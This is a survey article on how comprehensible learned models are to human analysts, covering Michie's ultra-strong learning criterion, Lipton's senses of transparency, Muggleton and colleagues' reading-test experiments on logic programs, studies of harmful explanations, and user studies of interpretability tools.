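# Comprehensibility of learned models to human analysts

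## What does it mean to understand a learned model?

A learned model is a rule for turning inputs into outputs that an algorithm has fitted to data. Lenders use such models to score loan applications, hospitals use them to estimate risk, and physicists use them to speed up simulations. A learned model is comprehensible to the extent that people who study it can understand it well enough to apply it to a new case, question it, or correct it. The analyst who studies the model may be a statistician, a doctor or a chemist. Research on comprehensibility is nearly as old as machine learning, and it draws on philosophy and psychology as well as computer science, partly because researchers still disagree about what understanding is.

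The term "model" is easier to define. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, define a model as any fixed function that produces a prediction from an input x, given parameters θ (theta), the numbers set during training. Newton's law of gravity is also a model under this definition. They even take it as an axiom that learned models differ from classical scientific ones only in size.

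### One task, five models

Suppose a hospital wants to know which pneumonia patients are at high risk of dying, and records two things about each patient, age in years and breaths per minute. (The figures that follow are invented.) A decision tree handles this as a series of branching tests:

- Is the patient over 65? If not, low risk.
- If so, is the breathing rate 30 or more? If not, low risk; if so, high risk.

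The model classifies a 70-year-old patient who takes 32 breaths a minute as high risk. An if-then rule can express the same model in one line: IF age > 65 AND breathing rate ≥ 30 THEN high risk, OTHERWISE low risk. Any decision tree can be translated into rules like this, though a tree with eighty tests produces many rules.

A linear formula weighs the inputs and adds them up:

score = 0.04 × age + 0.10 × breathing rate, with high risk above 5.5

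The same patient scores 2.8 + 3.2 = 6.0, which is again high risk. But the two models disagree about a 40-year-old who breathes 40 times a minute. The tree stops at the age test and returns low risk, while the formula gives 1.6 + 4.0 = 5.6, just over the threshold for high risk. In the formula, a very bad value on one input can outweigh a good value on the other.

A generalised additive model, or GAM, keeps the adding and drops the straight lines:

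prediction = constant + f1(age) + f2(breathing rate)

Each f is a curve, called a shape function, that shows how a single input moves the prediction. The curve for age might run flat until 50 and then climb. The curve for breathing rate might dip in the middle, since fast breathing and very slow breathing are both bad signs. An analyst reads one value off each curve and adds them up. In this plain form, a GAM cannot make fast breathing count for more in old people than in young people.

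A neural network can. It multiplies the inputs by weights, adds up the results in several units, passes each total through a simple non-linear function, and then combines the units. With three units:

score = c + v1·h1 + v2·h2 + v3·h3, where each h = max(0, w1·age + w2·breathing rate + b), with its own w1, w2 and b

The network has 13 numbers, and no single one is "the effect of age", because age enters all three units. Networks in practical use are far larger. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) describe deep networks as having hundreds of layers and millions of parameters.

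### The demand for readable models

Some of the founders of machine learning thought that a program's findings should read like an expert's. Ryszard Michalski, who described learning as a search through symbolic descriptions, postulated in 1983 that the search should return descriptions "semantically and structurally similar to those a human expert might produce" from the same observations (quoted by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues). Each component should be a single "chunk" of information that translates directly into natural language. This demand is strict enough that a correct and short description would fail it if it used terms that no expert uses. Michalski did not specify who should judge the similarity or how.

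Donald Michie, a founder of artificial-intelligence research in Britain, came closer to a test. In 1982 he had raised the possibility that machines and people use mismatched representations, and he supposed that there is a "human window", a limited range of representations that people can take in. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) traces his later classification of learning systems to this idea. The classification dates from 1988, and Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, give its three criteria:

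- Weak: the system's predictions improve as it receives more data.
- Strong: the system also states its hypotheses in symbolic form.
- Ultra-strong: the system also teaches the hypothesis to a person, who then performs better than someone who has studied the training data alone.

Most modern machine learning aims only at the weak criterion, and some of it performs very well, so "weak" does not describe performance. Whether a system meets the strong criterion depends only on its notation, whereas the ultra-strong criterion depends on what a reader can do. Because a bright person may work out the pattern from raw examples, the system earns credit only for what its teaching adds beyond the training data. Muggleton and colleagues ran the first experiment on the ultra-strong criterion thirty years after it was proposed, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) still names ultra-strong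 learning as a central objective for machines that do science.

Michie had practical reasons for wanting learned models to be comprehensible. In *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, a report to the US Army, Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) argued that both computers and people must be able to interpret an expert system's rules, and that automating air-traffic control or nuclear accident warning without this was dangerous. They also hoped for software that could tutor experts in subjects too complex for anyone to master unaided. In *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills*, however, Michie accepted black boxes at the lowest levels of a machine-built theory and rejected them above "a certain level", which he left vague.

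*The Comprehensibility Manifesto* (Kodratoff, 1994) reported that the one constant across industrial applications of machine learning was that users wanted to comprehend the results. The applications differed in almost everything else, including the complexity of their algorithms and whether they could tolerate noisy data. Kodratoff asked his colleagues to stop giving "absolute supremacy" to accuracy and to the complexity of algorithms, and to make comprehensibility a research topic in its own right. He acknowledged that the main obstacle was that "we do not understand comprehensibility!" His evidence is thin, since it is one man's impression, given in the abstract of a lecture with no count of applications.

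### Why accuracy became the yardstick

That obstacle largely explains what happened next. Muggleton and colleagues put the turn of the 1990s down to measurement: researchers could readily measure predictive accuracy and could not measure comprehensibility. The standard calculation takes one line. Hold back n examples from training, compare each prediction f(x) with the true answer y, apply a penalty ℓ for the difference, and average:

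error = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(x), y)

Anyone with the data can compute this in moments, and no human reader appears in it.

The US defence research agency DARPA had funded artificial intelligence research for years on grand promises and needed a way to tell whether a project had made progress. In the late 1980s it adopted the Common Task Framework, in which contestants work on a concrete problem with public data and are scored on examples they have not seen. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, credit this framework with helping to move the field from symbolic methods toward machine learning. Around the same time, a graduate student named David Aha made a collection of datasets, the UCI repository, available for download. Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), describe how using datasets as benchmarks became central to applied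 work and remained so for decades.

Muggleton and colleagues single out Tom Mitchell's textbook definition of learning. A lecture note by Riddle (1998) gives a definition of the same type, in which a program learns if experience improves its performance on a class of tasks, according to some measure P. This definition allows for comprehensibility, since P could be a reader's score on a quiz about the model, but in practice P had to be something researchers already knew how to compute. Rüping (2006), in *Learning interpretable models*, still described interpretability as an often neglected criterion and a "fuzzy, subjective concept".

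Michie recounts a chess experiment that illustrates what accuracy alone fails to measure. The task was to identify illegal positions with king and rook against king, from six numbers giving the squares of the three pieces. Decision trees trained on 700 examples got 67% right, no better than always guessing "legal". With 15 extra inputs, the differences between pairs of those numbers, they reached about 98%. Each tree had some 40 to 50 nodes, and Michie found them bulky and opaque. A system of inductive logic programming (ILP), which takes examples and background knowledge and returns logical rules, produced theories that were short and clear but incomplete, the best of them 91% correct. The comparison was uneven, because the ILP system had only 100 examples per theory. Still, ranking by accuracy puts the trees with the extra inputs first and ignores the fact that people could read the rules.

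### Transparency, plausibility and single explanations

When interest in comprehensibility revived, its terms were poorly defined. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton complained that authors called their models interpretable without saying what they meant, and he sorted the term's meanings. One large group concerns transparency, or how the model works, which he divided into three senses.

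A model as a whole is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. Lipton notes that this requirement could refer to the size of the model or to the length of one calculation. The two can differ greatly, since a tree with a thousand endpoints may need only ten tests for any one patient. All five of the pneumonia models are simulatable, including the small network, which takes nine multiplications. Lipton denies that linear models, rules and trees are interpretable by nature, because large enough ones are harder to work through than a compact network.

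Decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. The GAM does well by this standard and the small network does badly. A linear formula of any length also fails if its inputs are anonymous or heavily processed.

Algorithmic transparency applies to the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on new data, but no one can guarantee this for deep networks. A model may be too large for anyone to read even when its training procedure is perfectly understood. Lipton adds that humans exhibit none of the three forms of transparency.

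Transparency in any of these senses is a property of the model or its training, whereas comprehensibility depends on how well someone who studies the model comes to understand it. Michie describes an 83-node decision tree for another chess ending as a theory "for Martians" and useless to humans, even though every node could be inspected.

Understanding a model is also different from finding it plausible, or believable. Lipton cites a model, described by Rich Caruana and colleagues, that gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. A doctor can grasp that pattern at once and apply it without error, but will probably not believe it. Conversely, a doctor might find a long formula plausible because its first few terms match what she learned at medical school, yet be unable to work out a single patient's score.

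Explaining a single prediction is narrower than understanding the model. A program may support its diagnosis of one tumour by showing similar tumours from its training data. Lipton calls this a post hoc explanation, which can be useful without revealing how the model works. It may help a doctor with that patient but leave her with no idea what the model will do with the next one. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, distinguish local interpretation, which identifies the parts of a data point that affected its prediction, from global interpretation, which identifies the features that matter for the learned concept in general.

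### Calculation, behaviour and world

Suppose that an analyst does want to understand the whole model. There are still three different things she might be after. She may want to follow its calculation, the steps from input to output. She may want to know its behaviour, so that she can say what it will do with cases she has not tried. Or she may want to learn about the part of the world it was fitted to, in this case pneumonia. Wetzel and colleagues separate calculation from behaviour under the names mechanistic and functional interpretation. Gambhir and colleagues draw their line elsewhere, between the structure of a model, which they call interpretability, and its connection to scientific knowledge, which they call explainability. (Barredo Arrieta and colleagues use "explainability" for the details and reasons that a model gives to a certain audience, so a reader who moves between these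 papers has to watch the words.)

A person can know exactly how a program calculates its output and still not understand its behaviour. A clear example, which involves no learning, comes from the computer scientist Ken Thompson, who worked out perfect play for the chess ending of queen against rook and stored the moves in a large table. The program only has to find the position in the table and read off the move. Thompson invited chess masters to play the winning side against it. According to Michie's account, which *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (2022) reproduces, the masters found the defence bizarre, because the king and rook wandered apart, and they found the experience upsetting. Michie and Hayes-Michie later studied a harder ending, two bishops against queen. They sent thirteen grandmasters a perfect line of play and asked them to divide it into phases. Only three replied,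 and all three asked that nobody use their comments publicly.

People can also learn how a model behaves while knowing almost nothing about how it computes. In *Machine Learning, Understanding, and Interaction*, Saint-Germier, Matuszewski and Bevilacqua studied CoMo, a program that lets people record gestures with a smartphone and attach a sound to each. Dancers in their workshops found by trial and error that the program ignores the phone's height, and that standing still for too long after pressing "record" makes the stillness part of the gesture. They adjusted their movements until they could rely on the response, without knowing anything about the statistical model inside. Saint-Germier and colleagues also make the converse point that someone who knows that the model's internal states can naturally be interpreted as stages of a gesture still has trouble guessing which recordings will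 work. The evidence comes from observing workshops, not from a scored test, so it shows that behavioural understanding occurs but not how common or deep it is.

An analyst can fully understand a model's calculation and behaviour and still be wrong about the world. In the asthma case, the pattern was presumably real in the data, because patients with asthma received more aggressive treatment and so died less often. An analyst could follow every step of the model, predict every output, and conclude that asthma protects against pneumonia. A hospital that acted on this conclusion might withhold the treatment that produced the pattern. Lipton gives a subtler example, a linear model for the risk of flu. Its weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and weak immunity. Each version is easy to read, but a naive reader would draw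 opposite conclusions from them.

In the remaining combination, the model's link to the world is firm but its calculation is obscure. Physicists accept this when they train networks to imitate slow simulations. They can't follow the network's calculation, but they know the physics it copies and can check the limits within which the copy holds. Gambhir and colleagues insist that the obscurity can never be total, because one has to identify some component or behaviour of a model before one can relate it to anything known. That seems right, and it means that the three kinds of understanding are not wholly independent, since relating a model to the world requires at least a partial grasp of what the model does.

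### Does comprehensibility belong to the model or to the reader?

In *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), the philosopher Henk de Regt argues that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. His criterion was meant for scientific theories, but it carries over fairly well to learned models. Someone who knows that a gas consists of moving molecules can see that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. Seeing this takes training but no equations. For de Regt, intelligibility depends on both the qualities of the theory and the skills of its users, so a theory can be intelligible to one generation of physicists and not to another. By his criterion, the pneumonia GAM is intelligible to a doctor if she can look at the two curves and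 tell roughly how the risk changes for an older patient, and being able to add up the values exactly would not be enough.

The rival view treats interpretability as a property of the model. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call it a "passive characteristic of a model", though they then define explainability relative to an audience. Gambhir and colleagues treat interpretability as primarily a feature of a model's form and compare it to description length, the size of the shortest program that would reproduce the model. They point out that Newton's law of gravitation is equally interpretable whatever the value of the gravitational constant. They also qualify their position, calling interpretability "user-defined" elsewhere in the same review. The view has practical appeal because, if interpretability belongs to the model, a computer can measure it and a learning algorithm can aim for it without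 anyone having to recruit readers.

The importance of this disagreement depends on how much readers differ. Lipton suggests that because all people have limited memory and patience, the ambiguity in "reasonable time" might span only several orders of magnitude. That range is narrow enough to rule out anyone absorbing a million weights, but it doesn't settle whether a cardiologist can understand a tree of forty nodes. De Regt's view is the better guide in such cases. Muggleton and colleagues build the same point into their definition, which gives a program's comprehensibility only with respect to a stated human population, so a single tree can have one value for chess masters and another for beginners.

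## How can comprehensibility be measured?

In 2016 researchers had two main ways of measuring how well people understand a learned model. Some counted the model's parts, such as the nodes of a decision tree, and assumed that a model with fewer parts was easier to understand. Others asked people whether they found a model understandable, or which of two models they found more understandable. Bibal and Frénay (2016), in *Introduction to Interpretability in Machine Learning*, describe a weakness in each method. Counting can hardly compare models of different types, since nobody knows how many tree nodes are equivalent to one unit of a neural network. Surveys can compare such models, but the answers are hard to quantify. The two groups of researchers also largely ignored each other, so nobody had checked the counts against readers' opinions. Neither method tests whether a reader can use the model.

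### A reading test for programs

Muggleton and colleagues took their measure from the comprehension tests that schools give to children. A pupil reads a passage and answers questions about it, some of which require her to infer things the passage leaves unstated, and her score is the share she gets right. They replaced the passage with a logic program, which is a set of if-then rules about relations between things, and defined its comprehensibility as follows:

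C(S, P) = the mean accuracy with which people from population S classify new cases from P's domain, after studying program P briefly and without looking at it again

The new cases have to be a random sample. If C is 1, everyone in the population gets everything right. Four more quantities might predict C or stand in for it:

- Inspection time, T(S, P), is how long people study the program, on average, before they apply it.
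- Predicate recognition, R(S, p), is the proportion of people who see a relation under a meaningless name and give it the correct everyday one. (A predicate is a named relation, such as "father".)
- Naming time, N(S, p), is how long they study the program, on average, before they offer a name.
- Textual complexity, Sz(P), is the number of times that predicates, functions and variables occur in the program.

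Only textual complexity can be computed without testing readers. The rule "p(X,Y) if father(X,Z) and father(Z,Y)" contains three predicates and six variables, counting repeats, so its complexity is 9. Muggleton and colleagues expected comprehensibility to rise with recognition and to fall as inspection time and textual complexity rose. They also expected people to come up with correct names for predicates such as p faster than wrong ones.

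Michie's ultra-strong criterion, under which a machine has to teach people something they would not get from the data alone, needs two more definitions. C(S, E) is people's accuracy after studying only a set of examples E. C(S, M(E)) is their accuracy after studying the program that algorithm M learned from those examples. C(S, P) in effect scores people's answers against the program, while the other two score them against the concept the program is supposed to capture. This makes no difference when the program is right, but a doctor who perfectly understood the pneumonia model that gives asthmatics a low risk would get a perfect score against the program and a lower one against the concept.

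### Family relations under other names

The first experiment took place in April 2016 with 78 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück, all of whom had taken at least one course in the logic programming language Prolog. Each student saw a family tree and four programs. The programs defined grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor, but each called its relation simply "p". Some students saw the words "father" and "mother" in the rules, and others saw "q1" and "q2", with two-letter codes in place of people's names. Every student got two of the programs with an invented predicate, p1, which meant "parent", and two without it. With p1, the grandparent program has three rules:

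- p(X,Y) if p1(X,Z) and p1(Z,Y)
- p1(X,Y) if father(X,Y)
- p1(X,Y) if mother(X,Y)

Without p1, it needs four rules, one for each combination of father and mother.

Seven questions followed each program. Five asked whether p held between two people, and two asked which people stood in the relation to someone. The students also had to say what p meant, some before the seven questions and some after. Their scores differed a good deal according to whether they got the name right:

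| Relation | Mean score of 7, correct name | Wrong name | No name given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 6.68 (28 students) | 5.15 (46) | 4.75 (4) |
| Grandparent | 6.56 (50) | 5.04 (23) | 3.40 (5) |
| Great-grandparent | 6.76 (54) | 5.78 (18) | 3.00 (6) |
| Ancestor | 5.75 (32) | 3.08 (39) | 2.86 (7) |

The gap is widest for "ancestor", whose program refers to itself (X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of an ancestor of Y). Students who misnamed it tended to choose something too general, such as "related". On the question format that Muggleton and colleagues print, someone who guessed at random and never ticked "don't know" would average about 3 points, so these students did no better than guessing. The average C over all 78 students is about 0.59 for "ancestor" and 0.89 for "great-grandparent".

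Students who found the right name for the relation a program defines tended to score higher on questions about it, but this correlation doesn't show that finding the name makes a program usable. A student who is good at tracing rules will probably do well at both, and Muggleton and colleagues accept that success with the questions might be what leads to the name. A pilot study with 16 computing students at Imperial College London gives some support to the causal claim. About a third of the students made notes on their question sheets, and some of the notes show that they worked out names for the relations before answering the questions, although nobody had told them to. The closest thing to a causal test is the order of the tasks, which the experimenters controlled. Students who had to think of a name before the questions did not generally score higher than those who named the relation afterwards.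 Being asked for a name is different from finding the right one, so this result doesn't refute the causal claim, but it doesn't provide experimental support for it either.

Scores were higher on all four programs when the rules used "father" and "mother". The difference was statistically significant only for grandfather (an estimated 1.55 points, p = 0.03), though it was borderline for great-grandparent (p = 0.069).

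The invented predicate helped less than its designers hoped. It helped in one combination of conditions, the great-grandparent program with meaningless names and the naming question last. It saves the most text there, cutting the complexity defined above from 96 to 24. Even so, the estimated gain of 1.59 points had a p-value of 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05 for statistical significance.

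The grandfather results may be unreliable because the two versions of that program, as printed, define different relations. The version without the invented predicate defines X as the father of one of Y's parents, while the version with it defines X as a parent of Y's father, which includes the paternal grandmother and excludes the maternal grandfather. If the students saw the program as printed, some of those counted as naming the relation incorrectly may have read it correctly. This might also explain why only 28 students named this relation correctly, while 54 correctly named great-grandparent.

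Inspection time was a poor substitute for the test. Slower students tended to score lower, but the correlation was −0.38, so inspection time leaves about 86% of the variation in scores unexplained.

The experiment also departs from the definition. Students saw the program again beside the first question, so they did not work strictly from memory. The seven questions were a fixed set about a family tree the students had just studied, whereas the definition requires a random sample of new cases. The experimenters also dropped six students who had answered "don't know" more than half the time, which raises the average. These choices have little effect on comparisons between conditions, but they are a reason not to put much weight on a C of 0.59 as an absolute number. Scores also depend on the population tested. In the London pilot, where the students had a stronger background in programming,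 13 of the 16 answered every question on the same four programs correctly.

### The chemistry task

In December 2016, Muggleton and colleagues tested the ultra-strong criterion on 43 undergraduates from Osnabrück. They disguised the grandparent problem as laboratory work. The students read a list of which substances turn into which others through reaction q1 or q2, along with ten test results, half of them positive, for whether a pair of substances was "exothermic". The hidden rule was that a pair is exothermic if the first substance leads to the second in exactly two reactions, of either type. Metagol, an ILP system, learned this from examples and expressed it in four rules, such as "exothermic(X,Y) if q1(X,Z) and q2(Z,Y)".

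The experimenters split the students at random. One group of 22 first tried to work out the rule from the data and answered seven questions. They then saw Metagol's rules and took an equivalent test. The other 21 did an unrelated task, to even out time and effort, before seeing the rules and taking the test.

Of the 22 students who tried to find the rule, 13 wrote something down and one got it right. The analysis leaves that student out. The remaining 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 from the data alone and 5.24 after seeing the rules. The group that saw the rules immediately averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different from 5.24 (p = 0.119).

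Comparing the two groups on their first attempt, 1.76 against 4.33, is cleaner than using the larger rise from 1.76 to 5.24, because the students who scored 5.24 were taking the test for the second time. Based on the published means and spreads, the first-attempt difference is between three and four standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Including the excluded student, who had perfect scores, would raise the 1.76 only to about 2.0.

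So the experiment meets Michie's criterion, although part of the gain may have come from increased confidence. The first-test score of 1.76 is below the 3 or so points expected from guessing, which suggests that many students ticked "don't know" on that test and were more willing to choose an answer once they had rules to follow.

The result does not generalise very far, because it concerns one concept learned from error-free data, and the students already knew how to read rules in this notation. Muggleton and colleagues infer that there is a class of concepts that people find hard to discover and easy to apply. But any of these students would have recognised "grandparent" in a family tree, so much of the difficulty came from disguising the concept and from a session of about 20 minutes. No group read a person's explanation, such as "count two steps", which might have worked better than the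 machine's four rules. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* argues that a machine should model what its particular reader already knows and adapt its teaching to that. Metagol did not do this, and its readers happened to be well prepared.

### When an explanation makes people worse

Nothing in the comparison guarantees that the machine's rules will help. A student who half understands a long rule may drop a rough method that was working and put nothing usable in its place. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, therefore define the explanatory effect of a learned theory as a difference, which can be negative:

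explanatory effect = accuracy after studying the examples with an explanation based on the learned theory − accuracy after studying the examples alone

A theory is beneficial to a group of people if the result is above zero, and harmful if it is below.

To look for both outcomes, they used noughts and crosses, again in disguise, because too many people already play the ordinary game well. The board in their Island Game is a map of three islands with three territories each, and every territory has one or more resources. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The structure is identical to noughts and crosses, but the winning sets of three don't look like lines.

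A program called MIPlain had learned a winning strategy for the first player. To win in one move, the player completes a three. The rest of the strategy depends on pairs, where a pair is two of a possible three with the last place still free. To win in two moves, the player makes a move that leaves them with two pairs and the opponent with none, since the opponent can block only one pair. To win in three, the player makes a move that gives them exactly one pair, after which they can reach a position that wins in two.

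Participants first chose moves in 15 positions, five at each of these distances from victory. They then trained on nine more positions, where they picked between two moves and learned which was right. Half of the participants also got a written and visual explanation based on MIPlain's rules. Finally, all participants chose moves in rotated and flipped versions of the first 15 positions.

The main sample came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Of 90 participants, Ai and colleagues analysed 58 whose scores before training were close to average, 29 with explanations and 29 without. On positions that can be won in one move, the explanations had no detectable effect. On two-move positions, the group with explanations did better than the group without (p = 0.028). On three-move positions, the two groups started with similar scores, but the scores of the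 group with explanations then fell (p = 0.005).

Ai and colleagues account for this pattern with what they call a cognitive window, which has two bounds. One limits how complicated a theory can be for people to take it in. They treat learning as a search through possible programs and count the programs in the search space. With n rules, m rule templates, p predicates and at most j conditions per rule, the count is

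m^n × p^((1+j)n)

MIPlain used four templates, two predicates and at most two conditions per rule, so each additional rule multiplies the number of possible programs by 32. Two rules give 1,024 programs, four give about a million, and the seven rules of the three-move strategy give about 34 billion. If this number exceeds what a group of people can handle, the learned theory is expected to harm them.

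The other bound is on the effort of applying a theory once someone has learned it. Each symbol a person has to hold in mind while working through the rules counts as one unit. A board of nine squares counts as 10 units, one for the board and one for each square, and finding a single legal move from it takes 34. The explanation helps only if the total is lower than the effort of solving the problem from the rules of the game alone. MIPlain's notion of a pair saves a lot of looking ahead in the longer strategies, but it saves nothing for a one-move win, since any player would complete a three anyway.

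The predictions fit the results, but they relied on limits drawn from the same experiment. Ai and colleagues set these limits, two rules for the Mechanical Turk group and four for a group of students, by looking at how much of the strategy participants could describe in writing. A fairer test would set the limit using one group of people and try it on another. It is also unclear why someone who is shown a rule should have to search for it among 34 billion others.

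The experimental evidence for harm is narrow too. A second Island Game sample, at the University of Bamberg, showed no significant effect, but it had only nine usable students, seven with explanations and two without. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses, on London undergraduates, German middle-school pupils and Mechanical Turk workers, found no consistent effect. Ai and colleagues suggest that the adults already knew the game and that the explanations overwhelmed the children. Both suggestions are plausible, but they were made after the results were known. Only one sample out of five showed the full pattern. Even in that sample, the evidence for benefit is weaker than the evidence for harm, because a p-value of 0.028 is weak support when there are three kinds of position to test.

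Nobody in any group wrote a good description of the three-move strategy, yet between 48% and 74% of their choices were correct on the moves they were asked to describe. Mistakes are over-represented among these moves because the experimenters preferred to ask about wrong and hesitant choices. So the same person can score quite differently on stating a rule and on applying it.

### Performance tests and ratings

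Many user studies still ask people how clear or easy they found an explanation. These ratings are easy to collect and can help a designer find which part of a screen annoys people, but people may rate an explanation highly without understanding it, or poorly even though they understand it. Bibal and Frénay mention doctors who may reject a small, readable decision tree because they think it is too simple to represent a complex illness. Their low opinion of the tree would not show whether they could follow it.

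The usual performance test for models that are not logic programs is forward simulation, in which people see an explanation and predict what the model will do. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter* (2026) used 20 such predictions as its main measure, fixed in advance, and collected ratings separately as "perceived" understanding. Neither knowledge of the subject nor visual intuition could help with the task, so people who beat chance must have learned something about the model's rule. When such knowledge does help, participants can score well by giving the sensible answer if the model usually gives it too. The study treats prediction as a minimal requirement and one of several abilities that make up understanding, and people who can predict a model will not necessarily work well with it.

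Higher ratings did not mean better performance in an attempt to repeat the ultra-strong result with explanations written by language models. *LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Yet Suffice for Teaching Humans Active Learning Strategy* (2025) describes a pipeline in which an ILP system learned the rules, some language models turned them into English, and others scored the texts. The pipeline's explanations received higher ratings than those from fixed templates or from simply prompting a language model, but in the trial with people they gave no advantage over learning without any explanation.

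Two studies from 2026 examined harder material, displays of a language model's internal workings. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a web application with three pages. One shows how strongly each word of the input influenced the output, another places a prompt on a map of task types, and the third traces a path through the model's internal features. A second AI model writes a plain-language explanation of each picture. Eighteen computer science undergraduates used and rated all three pages and answered three multiple-choice questions on each.

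The students rated the task map and the feature paths higher than the page on input words (p = 0.006), whose heatmap got the lowest median for ease of use, 3 out of 5. Their scores on the questions varied little with experience. Students with the most experience of language models got everything right, the intermediate group scored 0.98 and the novices 0.95. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30 and not significant (p = 0.23), which Eidt and Feldhus take as a sign that the system reduced barriers to comprehension for the less experienced.

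The data don't support that reading. With nine questions, the novices' score of 0.95 means they missed less than half a question each on average, so the test may simply have been too easy to show a difference. Eidt and Feldhus report no group that saw the pictures without the written explanations, and the students often asked the person running the session for context, so the high scores could have come from the pictures, the explanations or that person's help. With 18 people, a correlation of 0.30 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to almost 0.7. A study would need around 85 participants to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of that size.

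Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) ran the better-controlled study, *PatchLens*. Their tool shows the words closest to a language model's internal state at every layer. Users can drag a state from one prompt into another and see whether the output changes, for instance whether a sentence about the Colosseum now ends in "Paris". They randomly assigned 61 people with no formal background in AI to use either PatchLens (32 people) or Transformer Explainer (29), an established visual guide to the architecture of language models. Everyone then answered thirteen multiple-choice questions on how language models produce text.

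The PatchLens group averaged 7.44 correct answers and the Transformer Explainer group averaged 8.66. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 questions in favour of Transformer Explainer to 0.34 in favour of PatchLens. Lincroft and colleagues rightly call this result inconclusive and claim neither a difference nor equality. Their design could reliably detect only a gap of 2.20 questions or more.

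Unlike the test results, the ratings tended to favor PatchLens. PatchLens users rated their ability to explain each topic at 3.45 out of 5 and the others rated theirs at 3.30, which is no clear difference. PatchLens users also found their session less mentally demanding (a median of 7 against 8 on a ten-point scale, p = 0.009), and gave slightly higher average ratings for usability, engagement and how easy the explanations were to follow. Anyone who had collected only the ratings would have concluded that PatchLens explains better, which the test does not support.

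Within each group, however, people who rated their understanding more highly also tended to know more, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.52. Ratings can therefore give some indication of which of two users of the same tool understood more, but still be a bad guide to which tool taught more. One possible reason is that people judge themselves against the material they have seen, so a tool that leaves out the difficult parts makes them feel competent.

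The knowledge test was also flawed, because all four answers to one question referred to the model's "weights", a word that Transformer Explainer uses and the PatchLens lessons do not. Without that question, the gap shrinks from 1.22 to 0.91. A PatchLens user might have understood the idea but not recognised the term, so a performance test meant to measure understanding can also measure vocabulary. The questions were about language models in general, and participants did not have to predict what the model in front of them would do, so the study does not measure comprehensibility in the sense of C(S, P).

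A small sample can be enough when the effect is large. The chemistry experiment had only 43 students, which was enough because the rules raised scores by two and a half points out of seven. The PatchLens study can reasonably rule out a large advantage for PatchLens on the test it used. It also found that 21 of the 32 PatchLens users wrote a prompt from scratch, compared with only one of the 29 others, a difference large enough to detect with so few people. But 61 participants are too few to show whether there is a difference of about one question in thirteen. If the true difference is the 1.22 questions observed, a study would need roughly 200 participants to detect it reliably.

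## Is a smaller model easier to understand?

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues state in *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees* that most algorithms designed to produce comprehensible models use model size as a stand-in for comprehensibility. A program that compares thousands of candidate models can't test readers on each one.

The limits of working memory also suggest that smaller models are easier to understand. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, find it hard to imagine that anyone would call a 5,000-node decision tree as interpretable as a 5-node one. They cite the psychologist George Miller, who argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in working memory at once. But one item can contain several symbols. The letters CIAFBINSA are nine items to someone who reads them one by one and three to someone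 who sees CIA, FBI and NSA, so the number of symbols on the page may differ from the number of items a reader has to remember.

Preferring small models can also help a learning algorithm handle new cases. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) point out in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* that a program can fit error-free training data perfectly by turning every example into its own rule, but it will have learned nothing it can use on new cases. A preference for short rule sets guards against this, but people won't necessarily understand the shorter set better or believe it.

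### Counting symbols

Textual complexity, Muggleton and colleagues' count of predicates and variables, gives a concrete case. Their grandparent program takes four rules of 9 symbols each, or 36 in all. If it defines "parent" first, it takes one rule of 9 symbols and two of 6, or 21. The saving differs from one relation to another:

| Relation | Without "parent" | With "parent" |
|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 2 × 9 = 18 | 9 + 12 = 21 |
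| Grandparent | 4 × 9 = 36 | 9 + 12 = 21 |
| Great-grandparent | 8 × 12 = 96 | 12 + 12 = 24 |

The saving grows quickly with each generation. For an ancestor exactly n generations back, the count is 2^n × 3(n + 1) symbols without the definition and 3(n + 1) + 12 with it, so the count for a great-great-grandparent falls from 240 symbols to 27. "Grandfather" gets longer because one of its two steps has to be "father" anyway, so the definition removes only one rule of 9 symbols and adds 12.

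These counts did not predict scores well in the experiment on family relations. "Ancestor" has only 27 symbols with the definition and 30 without it, yet students scored much lower on it than on "great-grandparent", whose long version has 96. The ancestor rule refers to itself, so a reader has to apply it repeatedly to reach an answer, but this self-reference adds no more to the symbol count than any other predicate does.

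The computer scientist Alex Freitas compared five kinds of model in a position paper and objected to judging comprehensibility by size alone, which he considered over-simplistic, according to Piltaver and colleagues. He valued features of decision trees that size does not measure, such as their graphical layout and the independence of their branches. He also noted that the tree format can force a model to include irrelevant tests and repeat whole subtrees.

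An invented example shows how the repetition arises. A patient is at high risk if she is old and breathes fast, or if she is confused and has low blood pressure. That is two rules with four conditions. A tree that starts with age, for example, has to test confusion and blood pressure in two branches, one for young patients and one for old patients who breathe normally. With the tests for age and breathing, that makes six. The two models agree on every patient, so the difference in size comes entirely from the notation.

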